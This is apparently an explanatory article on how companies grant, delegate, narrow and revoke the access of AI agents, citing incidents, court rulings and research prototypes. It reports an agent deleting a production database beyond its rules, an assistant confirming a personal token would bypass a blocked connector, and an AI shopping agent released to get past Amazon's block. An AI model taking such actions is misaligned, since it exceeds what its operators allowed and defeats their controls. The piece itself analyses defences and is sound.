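The agent did have instructions. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover what the agent did, although the reason for the rule obviously did. The agent's answer, which Crane treats as a confession, is better evidence of what the instructions contained than of why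 the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry question, and may have produced a plausible explanation rather than the real one.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that each was in effect a master key. But *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, which a customer can narrow further to one environment. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

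Both accounts may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are restricted in where they work, not in which operations they can perform. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have saved the database. But Crane needed to manage domains for PocketOS's services, which probably required access to production. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a production token could be allowed to change domains but not to delete volumes. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, and that restriction may not have been available for the kind of token it was using.

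Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent used an older route into the same system, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirms that Railway also recovered the data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but Crane hadn't known whether they would help and had started by restoring a three-month-old copy.

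Railway doesn't need to know the agent's purpose or judge whether a deletion is sensible, because it keeps the deleted volume for two days, which gives the customer time to notice a mistake. A delay like this is often the best option where a purpose is impossible to check, but it suits only actions that a service can hold back or reverse. It wouldn't help once a competitor has seen a price list, for example.

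Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" there. That claim is too strong, because although a fixed set of tools limits the kinds of action an agent can take, the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has given it access to that project too.

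### A block on one route

An agent that finds one route closed may look for another, sometimes with its user's help. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* described two such cases in November 2026, both found by the security company NordLayer with its own monitoring product. In the first, an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from Confluence, which held the company's internal documentation. The company's approved connection between the assistant and Confluence appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether a personal API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it would.

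Confluence may have treated the request as authorized, because an API token normally carries the permissions of the person who creates it. If the employee was allowed to read the pages, the token gave the assistant the same access. The company's restriction on the assistant applied only to the connection the company had set up for it. To block access by token, the company would have to stop employees from creating tokens or let the assistant's machine reach Confluence only through the approved connection. TechRadar also advises companies to offer an approved way to do the work, since employees will otherwise find their own.

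In the second case, a coding assistant had a legitimate need for a token for GitLab, where the company stored its code. An engineer had asked the assistant to review some changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file that held the token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the personnel and reporting systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service. When the assistant later worked in a copy of the project that lacked the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

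Permission to read a file covers everything in it, so the company couldn't enforce its "only the GitLab token" rule while all the credentials were in one file. It could have put the GitLab token in its own file, or used a gateway that adds the token to requests so the assistant never sees it. NordLayer sells products against this kind of leak and chose which cases to publicise, so the cases don't show how common such leaks are. But both failures require only an ordinary office computer and an assistant trying to be helpful.

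### A check on each action

For payments, an operator can do better than hope that the agent understands its job. Suppose the company with the invoice agent gives the bank credential to its payment system and not to the agent. A payment could then work as follows:

1. The agent sends the payment system an invoice number. It can't choose the payee or the amount.
2. The payment system finds the invoice and looks for a purchase order that a person has approved.
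3. It compares the vendor, bank account and amount, and checks that nobody has already paid.
4. If everything matches, it pays. Otherwise it holds the payment and asks a named person.

The renewal should fail at the second step, because nobody has approved an order for another year. The payment system still can't detect the agent's reason for paying, but it relies on a record of what somebody decided to buy, which approximates the company's purpose much better than a list of vendors does. OpenAI recommends placing checks like this as close as possible to the effect they limit, so that they work regardless of what the agent has read or inferred.

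The check depends on that record. If the agent can also create purchase orders, it can approve its own renewal. If last year's order reads "document signing, up to €500 a year", the renewal may match it. If the signing service already has the company's card number, the agent can renew on the service's website without the payment system receiving a request to check. The company then also needs a limit at the signing service, such as an account for the agent that can send documents but not change the subscription.

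Combinations of permitted actions are harder to check. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. Either ability may be harmless alone, but together they allow a leak. A connection can also gain abilities after it has been approved. For example, an update might let the agent write to a service that it could previously only read. OpenAI advises companies to keep such additions off until someone has reviewed them.

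When a rule is too vague for software to enforce, the usual solution is to ask a person. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, written by an executive at the software company JumpCloud, proposes letting an invoice agent read documents and update certain fields but requiring approval before it changes a supplier's bank details. Approval makes sense here because such changes are rare and a wrong one could send money to a thief.

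Approvals work badly when they are frequent. If 1% of the purchasing agent's calls needed approval, somebody would have to decide a case every ten seconds and would soon be clicking "yes" without reading. The person also needs to see the effect of the action, such as "renew for 12 months at €480", not just the name of a familiar service. The approval should cover only that exact action, or the agent could get approval for one renewal and use it for another.

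Companies seem to be requiring human approval less often. In a JumpCloud survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, a quarter required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. Some companies may have replaced the reviews with automatic checks, which could be an improvement, but the published figures don't separate them from the ones that stopped checking.

A second AI model can review actions faster than a person, and it may recognise a renewal that a fixed rule would miss. But it can misjudge a renewal, and text that misled the first model may mislead the second. OpenAI therefore treats such reviews as advice and wouldn't rely on them alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically.

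### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent needs permission from its operator and from the service it uses. At PocketOS, the service accepted a request that the operator had never authorised. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, users wanted an agent to shop for them, but Amazon refused to allow it.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can use a customer's Amazon account to find products and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website which program is visiting. That line would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant's requests.

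Amazon tried to block the assistant anyway. Its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It also said that by hiding the assistant, Perplexity was interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add a product to a delivery they had already arranged.

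Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that the "only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Both arguments deserve consideration, even though both companies have money at stake in how people shop.

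The first judge sided with Amazon and, on 9 March 2026, issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the court decides the case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western US, paused the order eight days later.

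According to a news agency report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user gives Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. If that is right, the user's consent may not be enough, just as a tenant who lends out a key can't necessarily override the landlord's ban on a visitor. On Perplexity's view, the assistant is more like a tool the user operates, so only the user has entered.

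The Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as the user's tool and cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. No federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the hacking law applies to AI agents (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer. The assistant isn't a person, so the user is the one accessing Amazon, through the user's own computer, and Perplexity is unlikely to be liable under this law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals, and courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused.

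The court decided who had accessed Amazon but not whether Amazon had to allow that access, so the ruling does not establish that a working login is permission. The court limited its decision to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, it said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supports Amazon, argued in a brief that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The objection has some force, because the assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user, which makes it less like an ordinary tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil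 Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article with his own comments, sees problems on both sides. If websites can enforce any barrier through their terms, people may risk legal trouble in ordinary browsing unless they first check every site's rules. But Amazon had made its refusal clear, and websites need some power to keep out visitors that could harm them. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what each agent's maker does behind the scenes, and the line between supplying a tool and acting oneself is not yet clear.

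MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider on 10 September. Amazon then turned to its terms of service. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them, but this doesn't address Amazon's concern about storage, because Meta still holds the passwords.

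The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The appeals court had relied on users reaching Amazon through their own computers, so its reasoning would be much weaker if the mobile assistant's requests came from Perplexity's servers instead. In May the trial court had set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

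Until then, an operator shouldn't treat a successful login as proof that a website allows its agent. If the user is the one accessing the site, it may be the user who has broken its terms. The purchasing company should read its supplier's terms, tell the supplier that software places the orders, and get the answer in writing. If the supplier says no, the company will have to stop using the key, even though it will probably still work.

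## Limiting what agents can pass on to other agents

Suppose a company's purchasing agent hands its Polish quotations to a second agent that specialises in translation. The translator has to read files in the company's document system, so the purchasing agent delegates some of its own authority to it. On 31 March the company withdraws the purchasing agent's access. Whether the translator can still read the files on 1 April depends mostly on how it got its access.

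| How the purchasing agent passes on access | What the translator holds | Does withdrawing the purchasing agent's access stop the translator? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares its credential | The same token | Yes, once the document system refuses that token, but the company can't stop the translator alone |
| Exchanges its token at the issuer | A new token | Only if the issuer keeps a link between the two tokens |
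| Makes a narrower copy offline | A restricted copy of the token | Only if the document system learns that the original is no longer valid |

### Sharing a credential

Agents tend to share credentials unless a developer arranges otherwise. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents. They ran a LangGraph program with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three had a built-in way to limit what an agent can pass to a sub-agent, or to revoke what it has passed. The Model Context Protocol did somewhat better because each of its tokens works at only one server, but it has no rule for narrowing access when one agent hands work to another.

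A translator with the purchasing agent's own token can also change and sign documents. Dantuluri and Sundi measured this kind of excess access in a simulation with 8,100 possible actions and 2,000 random delegations. A compromised sub-agent with a shared token could perform all 8,100 actions. When they added a broker that gave each sub-agent its own narrow token and checked every call, a compromised sub-agent could perform only 1.5 actions on average. Both figures follow from the set-up, since the shared token covered everything and each narrow token covered only a small task. How much a real operator benefits depends on how precisely somebody can define each task.

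The broker also refuses any token that descends from a revoked one, which it can do because it issues all the tokens and every call passes through it. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, probably excluding network delay. The broker is an unreleased prototype of about 160 lines. Its authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

### Exchanging a token at the issuer

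OAuth has a standard procedure for getting the translator a token of its own, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out:

1. The agent's software sends the issuer the existing token. It can add a second token that identifies the translator.
2. The request names the service and the permissions the translator needs, here reading files in the document system.
3. The issuer applies its own policy and, if it agrees, returns a new token.

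The new token can name both the person whose authority it carries and the agent using it, along with any agents earlier in the chain. The standard calls this delegation. The issuer can instead allow impersonation, in which the token names only the person, so the document system can't tell the translator from the head of procurement. A company that may later want to block only the translator needs delegation.

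Neither kind has to stop working when the company revokes the purchasing agent's token. Jones and colleagues call the exchange a one-time event that "does not create a tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. An issuer may pass revocations on to the new tokens, but the standard doesn't require it. The standard also lets the issuer give the translator a refresh token if the translator will need access after the original credential stops working. This is reasonable for a job that runs overnight after the employee who started it logs out, but it could also keep the translator running well into April.

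Even without a refresh token, access can outlast the original token. Suppose each token lasts an hour, and the purchasing agent exchanges its own for a translator's token in the 59th minute. The translator then keeps its access for almost an hour after the original expires, and if it exchanges its token for a formatting agent's just before expiry, that agent gets nearly another hour. The issuer can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. To cut off access sooner, the issuer needs a record of which tokens came from which, so that it can revoke them together. Even then, a document system that validates tokens without contacting the issuer will accept them until they expire.

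Jones and colleagues warn that if the issuer doesn't check which program is requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Those tokens may still work after the stolen one is revoked.

### Narrowing a token offline

The purchasing agent could also give the translator a copy of a macaroon with an extra condition, and the translator could restrict that copy further for its own helper. Biscuits, a similar token, allow the same thing. Nobody has to contact the issuer, so the issuer has no record of the copies.

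South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation describes revocation in these arrangements as "largely unsolved". If a user withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to pass the withdrawal down a chain of offline tokens. With macaroons, part of the problem is that it is hard to revoke a single copy. Every copy carries the original's identifier, so the document system can stop all of them by refusing that identifier, but this also stops the copies that the company wants to keep. Any other service that accepts the macaroon has to make the same change. The document system can refuse the translator's copy alone only if the purchasing agent added a condition identifying that copy when it made it.

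South names several partial remedies. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for systems to notify each other of security events, including revocations. OpenID Provider Commands let a login provider order a service to end a particular account's session. The IPSIE working group is writing profiles so that companies implement such measures consistently. When a company permanently retires an agent, it should also delete the agent's identity at the login provider, which then tells connected services to remove the agent from their access lists.

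These messages help only if the service is set up to receive them and can tell which tokens they affect. The white paper's other remedy, capping the number of uses, limits the damage even if no message arrives, but only if the document system counts uses across all the offline copies.

### Authenticated delegation

A service may want proof of which person an agent represents, as well as of what the agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way to supply this using OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The user logs in to a provider that vouches for people's identities, registers the agent there, and signs a new kind of token. The agent can then present three tokens:

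- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token refers to the other two and gives the agent's permissions. It should also have an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it.

South and colleagues extend the idea to agents that pass work to other agents. In their example, a project-management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes the limits in ordinary language. Bob translates these into a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either Alice or the user approves it. Without that approval, Bob would be setting its own limits. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on its own, and they acknowledge that a user may miss an error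 in the translation.

If the user revokes Alice's delegation token, a service that checks the revocation address can refuse Alice. But Bob may be using its own credential for the accounts. The record of what Alice approved doesn't revoke that credential, so someone still has to connect the record to the credential.

The scheme also requires a separate sign-in for each service. An agent could skip these sign-ins and present its delegation token directly, but then the service can be less sure that the token is current. The login provider can also see which services each agent uses. South and colleagues proposed the scheme as a framework and did not test it experimentally.

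### A worker with two parents

So far the translator has worked for one agent. Suppose the company also has an invoice agent that uses it. Call the purchasing agent A, the invoice agent B and the translator C. C sometimes hands a file to D, a formatting agent at another firm. An arrow means that one party authorises another:

company → A, company → B, A → C, B → C, C → D

On 31 March the company withdraws A. If it also deletes C because A authorised C, the invoice agent loses its translator in the middle of legitimate work. If it leaves C unchanged, C may still hold the token it got through A and keep reading quotations.

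Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for deciding who should lose access. Let G be the graph of authorisations and reach(G) the set of agents that somebody can get to from the company by following the arrows. If the company removes a set of arrows R, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R),

meaning those that it was possible to reach before the removal but not after. The table compares this with a simpler method, which cuts off an agent and everything below it.

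| What the company removes | Who loses access under the rule | Who loses access under the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| company → A | A | A, C, D |
| A → C | Nobody | C, D |
| A → C and B → C | C, D | C, D |

Software will get the last row wrong if it works out each removal separately and adds up the results. Removing A → C alone affects no agent, and neither does removing B → C alone, so the software will leave C running without authority. It has to remove both arrows before calculating the effects. Liu and colleagues tried the separate method on 39,991 sets of removals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

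Company boundaries cause a company to delete too little when it checks only its own list of agents. If it removes both of C's parents, it will cut off C but miss D, which is not on that list.

In their main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and recorded who had authorised whom. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had been authorised by more than one parent. They then simulated removing one authorisation at a time. In 320 cases the affected agent still had another parent, and the rule always kept it working while the simpler method always cut it off. Because the repeats were deterministic, the 320 cases probably represent only 16 different situations. Across all 1,960 removals, the simpler method gave the right answer 35.7% of the time, and a method restricted to one company's agents did so 49.0% of the time.

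An answer counted as "right" if it agreed with the rule, so these results measure how often other methods depart from the rule, not whether the rule suits a particular company. The rule assumes that either parent's authorisation is enough. If the company requires both purchasing and finance to approve a translation, C should stop when A does, which would need a different formula. The software, a Python prototype, lets a service check signed evidence of who has lost access without asking a central system, but it does not specify how quickly news of a withdrawal reaches that service.

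The rule also has to be applied separately to each permission. If A authorised C to read quotations and B authorised it to read invoices, C should keep only the invoices when A's authority is revoked. Even if both parents had authorised the same files, C may still be working with A's token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes this as a way to launder A's authority through a shared worker. It proposes recording which authorisation C is currently using and switching C, in one indivisible step, to one that rests on B alone. If none exists, C loses access. A research prototype gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, which included shared authority, and a separate checker rejected all 44 records that the experimenters had deliberately falsified. The tests didn't involve any outside provider.

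### How much history the system has to keep

A company cannot apply either method if it has kept only a list of who has access today. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two cases. In both, a company authorises one agent, which authorises a second agent to export data. In one case, the company has also authorised the second agent directly. The list of who has access today is the same in both cases. But if the company then withdraws the first agent's authorisation, it should allow the export only in the case where it authorised the second agent directly.

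The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the length of the chain. If the company authorises the first of N agents and each agent authorises the next, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra authorisations that skip one or more links. Adding any of them leaves everyone's current access unchanged, but each can affect who keeps access after a later withdrawal. With 20 agents there are 190 of them, so 2¹⁹⁰ different histories can result in the same current access. Recording which of the 190 exist takes only 24 bytes, but the danger is that a person or program deletes the record because it looks redundant.

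A language model's summary can leave out information that a decision depends on. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of synthetic cases with opposite answers, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both cases right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with an extract of 256 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical, so the failure is not evidence about the model's reasoning. Four other models each got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs with extracts alone, and 15 or 16 when a trusted system also supplied the decision.

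In another test, closer to how a long-running agent works, two models, Qwen and Gemma, read events in batches and updated a limited memory after each batch. Using that memory, Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma answered 61. With an exact record, which would have fit within the same limit, Qwen answered 94 and Gemma 88. Some memories had lost necessary information, but in other cases the model answered incorrectly even though its memory was good enough.

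It is safer to keep the record outside the model and check it before each action. Choi and colleagues had Qwen propose actions in two sets of 128 cases, and it proposed eight unauthorised ones in each. All eight went ahead when the software treated the check as advice, but none did when the check could block an action. Choi and colleagues used synthetic cases and haven't tested what happens if the record is out of date.

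### Copies and new versions of an agent

Copying an agent can multiply its spending limit, just as delegating one purchase to two agents can. If the purchasing agent has a budget of 100 units and the company starts two copies that each keep the full budget, the copies can spend 200 units together. An agent that edits its own code and launches several new versions creates the same problem without anyone at the company deciding to copy it.

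Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose treating each copy or new version as a new agent with its own identity. A central ledger divides whatever the old version hasn't spent:

budget of copy 1 + budget of copy 2 ≤ original budget − amount already spent.

If the original agent has spent 25 of its 100 units, the copies share the remaining 75. The ledger activates the copies and cuts off the original in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both the original and the copies able to spend.

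Each version's record lists all the versions it descends from. When the company revokes a version, every later version that depends on it fails its next check, including any that were offline at the time. Those versions can continue only with a new authorisation that doesn't derive from the revoked one. The design can't handle the shared translator because it allows each version only one parent.

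Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 14 legitimate and 18 illegitimate cases, and it classified all 32 correctly. A method that checked each new version separately against its parent's limits got 29 right but missed the duplicated budget. Another, which revoked access down the chain of delegation, got 23 right. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the competing methods themselves, as simplified models. In another test, they killed the software at 16 points during a handover, and after each restart exactly one version had authority.

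They also placed the ledger around one modified agent from each of two public projects, and the ledger rejected requests from each agent's old version after the handover. Neither project has adopted the design. The prototype doesn't verify who is calling it, which a real deployment would have to do, and it can control only actions that pass through its checks.

### Restored backups

Restoring an agent from a backup can bring back access that somebody has withdrawn. If the company deleted the purchasing agent's tokens from its machine on 31 March but never revoked them at the issuer, a backup from February contains working copies. If the company did revoke them, the restored agent gets an error when it tries to use them.

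An agent can also regain a one-time approval after using it. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that receives a single-use token when a manager approves a deletion. After the deletion, an employee uses the agent's rewind feature to return it to the moment just after the approval. The agent has the token again, and the employee can direct it to delete something else. The service that performs the deletion can prevent this by recording which tokens have been used and rejecting them, since rewinding the agent doesn't change the service's record.

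A restored agent may also repeat an action by accident, since a service can treat its reworded request as a new one. In tests with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-32B model, *ACRFence* reports duplicate actions in all 10 trials with a restore and none of the 10 without one. The proposed fix records irreversible actions outside the agent and checks that record after a restore.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five agent frameworks and found the same kinds of failure across different designs, because a saved state leaves out things the agent depends on to continue securely. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out a standard for testing such software, including a check that an approval works only once. There is little research on the subject. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* surveyed, only 27 offered any way to roll an agent back.

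Zhu and Wang's design treats a restored version of an agent as a new agent, even if its code is identical to the old one's. It needs fresh approval, and money the earlier version spent still counts against the spending limit. In their test of an ordinary succession, the old version had spent 90 of 100 units, so its successor could spend only the remaining 10. The same limit would apply to a restored version.

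All of this assumes that nobody rolls back the ledger. If the issuer's database fails on 2 April and an administrator restores a copy from 30 March, the issuer loses its record of the revocations made on 31 March. Liu and colleagues guard against this by publishing a signed count of the revocation log's entries, so a service that has already seen a higher count will reject the older log. A company without this safeguard should reapply every revocation made since the backup before letting any agent reconnect.

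## Narrowing or withdrawing access while an agent runs

On the afternoon of 10 March, the head of procurement finds that the purchasing agent has signed a delivery contract. The company can withdraw all the agent's access, or narrow it so that the agent can read price lists but not change or sign documents. The agent is still making 10 calls a second, so it can make up to 600 more calls for each minute that passes before the company's decision takes effect.

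### How a changed rule reaches a service

The strictest arrangement is to check every call. The document system sends the agent's identity, the action and the file to a policy service, which applies the current rules and allows or refuses the call. A rule change therefore takes effect at the agent's next call. This agent alone would generate 36,000 checks an hour, and someone has to decide whether the document system refuses or accepts calls when the policy service is down. Refusing them stops the agent, but accepting them means that an attacker who can take down the policy service can keep an agent running after its access has been withdrawn.

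The document system can instead check the token with the issuer, using a standard OAuth request called introspection. Services often reuse an answer for a short time to avoid repeated lookups. If the document system reuses each answer for a minute, the agent can make up to 600 calls after the revocation.

Under the Shared Signals Framework, the issuer sends the document system a signed event, such as "session revoked", when something changes. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested both of the framework's delivery methods. With push, the issuer sends each event as it happens and the document system acknowledges it. With polling, the document system collects waiting events at intervals. Either way, it can check tokens against the events it already has, without querying the issuer on each call.

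If the document system does none of this, the company has to wait for the token to expire.

### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, normally issues access tokens that last about an hour. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now also offers continuous access evaluation, which is based on pushed events. When an administrator revokes an employee's access to SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, it works like this:

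1. Entra ID sends SharePoint a revocation event.
2. The employee's software sends SharePoint a request with a token that has not yet expired.
3. SharePoint finds the event and refuses the request. Its reply includes a "claim challenge", which tells the software to get a new token.
4. The software goes back to Entra ID, which checks the current conditions and asks the employee to log in again.

An unattended agent that works through an employee's login would get stuck at the last step, because nobody is there to log in.

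Microsoft's documentation, as it stood in December 2025, gives very different delays for different changes:

| Change | Documented delay | Most calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone disables an account, resets its password or revokes its sessions | Usually near real time, but up to 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| A request arrives from a network address that the policy doesn't allow | None | 0 |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's membership | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes | 864,000 |

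Narrowing an account's access can therefore take much longer than withdrawing it. If the company removes an account from the group that may edit contracts, the change could take a day to reach SharePoint. When a change is urgent, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well, which briefly interrupts access and forces the software to get a new token under the new policy. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and enables it again straight away, SharePoint typically takes 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange, Microsoft's email service, takes 35 to 40.

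The instant location check works only for rules written as lists of network addresses. If the company writes "EU only" as a list of countries, Entra ID issues a one-hour token without the instant check, so an agent that moves to Virginia could make up to 36,000 more calls. The same happens if the company's location policies contain more than 5,000 address ranges.

Another exception covers networks that send login traffic and file traffic through different addresses. Entra ID may then receive a login from a permitted address while SharePoint receives requests from a forbidden one. By default, Entra ID treats the user as being in a permitted place and issues a one-hour token that suspends SharePoint's address check. Administrators can turn this exception off with a strict mode, which was still in preview. The purchasing company could avoid most of these problems by sending all the agent's traffic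 through its Frankfurt gateway and listing only that gateway's addresses.

Microsoft lets tokens under continuous evaluation last up to 28 hours because events are supposed to end access when necessary. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) objects that this is reasonable only if all applications and services respond to the events, and not all of them do. The objection is slightly too broad, because software that doesn't support continuous evaluation still gets a token that lasts about an hour. The long lifetime is more dangerous when a change isn't one of the events Microsoft sends. For example, the end of a project on 31 March isn't an event unless somebody disables the account. An administrator can shorten the lifetime of a user's tokens to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often the user has to sign in.

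ERNW (2026), a German security company, analysed 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 supported continuous evaluation. In its tests of supported services, SharePoint and Teams cut off access after about 10 seconds and Exchange after about five minutes, well within Microsoft's 15-minute limit. But software can request a token that doesn't respond to events, because neither Entra ID nor the services require the kind that does. Even Microsoft's own applications sometimes request ordinary tokens.

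ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) adds that Microsoft offers no public way for other companies to register their services. The purchasing company's supplier therefore couldn't register its service, although it could accept events from other issuers through the Shared Signals standard.

### Accounts that belong to programs

The feature covers even less for accounts that no person uses. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works for these accounts only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data. The three triggers for revocation are disabling the account, deleting it, and a high-risk rating from Microsoft's software. The developer of the program that uses the account also has to opt in.

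Managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud creates for programs so that nobody has to store a key, don't support the faster revocation. An operator who follows good advice to avoid stored keys may therefore lose it. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* calls the lack of policies for managed identities a "significant gap". The existing policies for programs cover only those registered in a company's own directory, not other companies' cloud software or any application shared between organisations.

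Removing a single permission is not one of the three events, so if the company revokes the agent's permission to write files but leaves its account active, the agent may keep that permission until its token expires. Under continuous evaluation a program's token can last 24 hours, long enough for 864,000 calls at ten a second. It is safer to disable the account, remove the permission, enable the account again and test that the old token can no longer write.

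Microsoft also has a newer kind of account for AI agents, the agent identity. Entra ID applies the purchasing company's policies when the agent requests a token, which Microsoft says typically happens when the old one expires or a critical event occurs. As of March 2026, Microsoft didn't support location conditions for agent identities, nor the sign-in frequency setting that shortens a user's tokens. A policy could only block an agent it matched. The company could use one to stop the agent, but not to require it to run in the EU.

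Even blocking an agent requires a policy. Microsoft warns that without one, Entra ID can record that an agent is high risk and still issue it tokens.

### PORTICO and the end of a subtask

In all these systems, a person or program has to detect that an agent should lose access. A coding agent may need a file for ten minutes and then keep access to it for the rest of the day because nobody thinks to revoke it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and removes each temporary permission when the subtask that needed it ends.

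One of its test tasks is to add a timeout setting to a program, which requires changes in two files. It works like this:

1. Before the task, somebody writes a contract, a structured list of permissions. The agent may edit the first file from the start and may ask for the second. It may never read the packaging notes.
2. The agent asks for the second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that subtask.
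3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it removes the handle from the tools that the agent can see, and refuses the handle if the agent tries it again.

The agent can't extend its access by claiming it still needs the file, because PORTICO ends the subtask only on evidence from outside the model, such as a test result or a person's decision.

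Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. In ten runs of each, the agent tried to reread a file after its permission to do so should have ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. Both systems worked as designed, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often an agent would try this. Rereading a file is also fairly harmless when the agent has already seen its contents.

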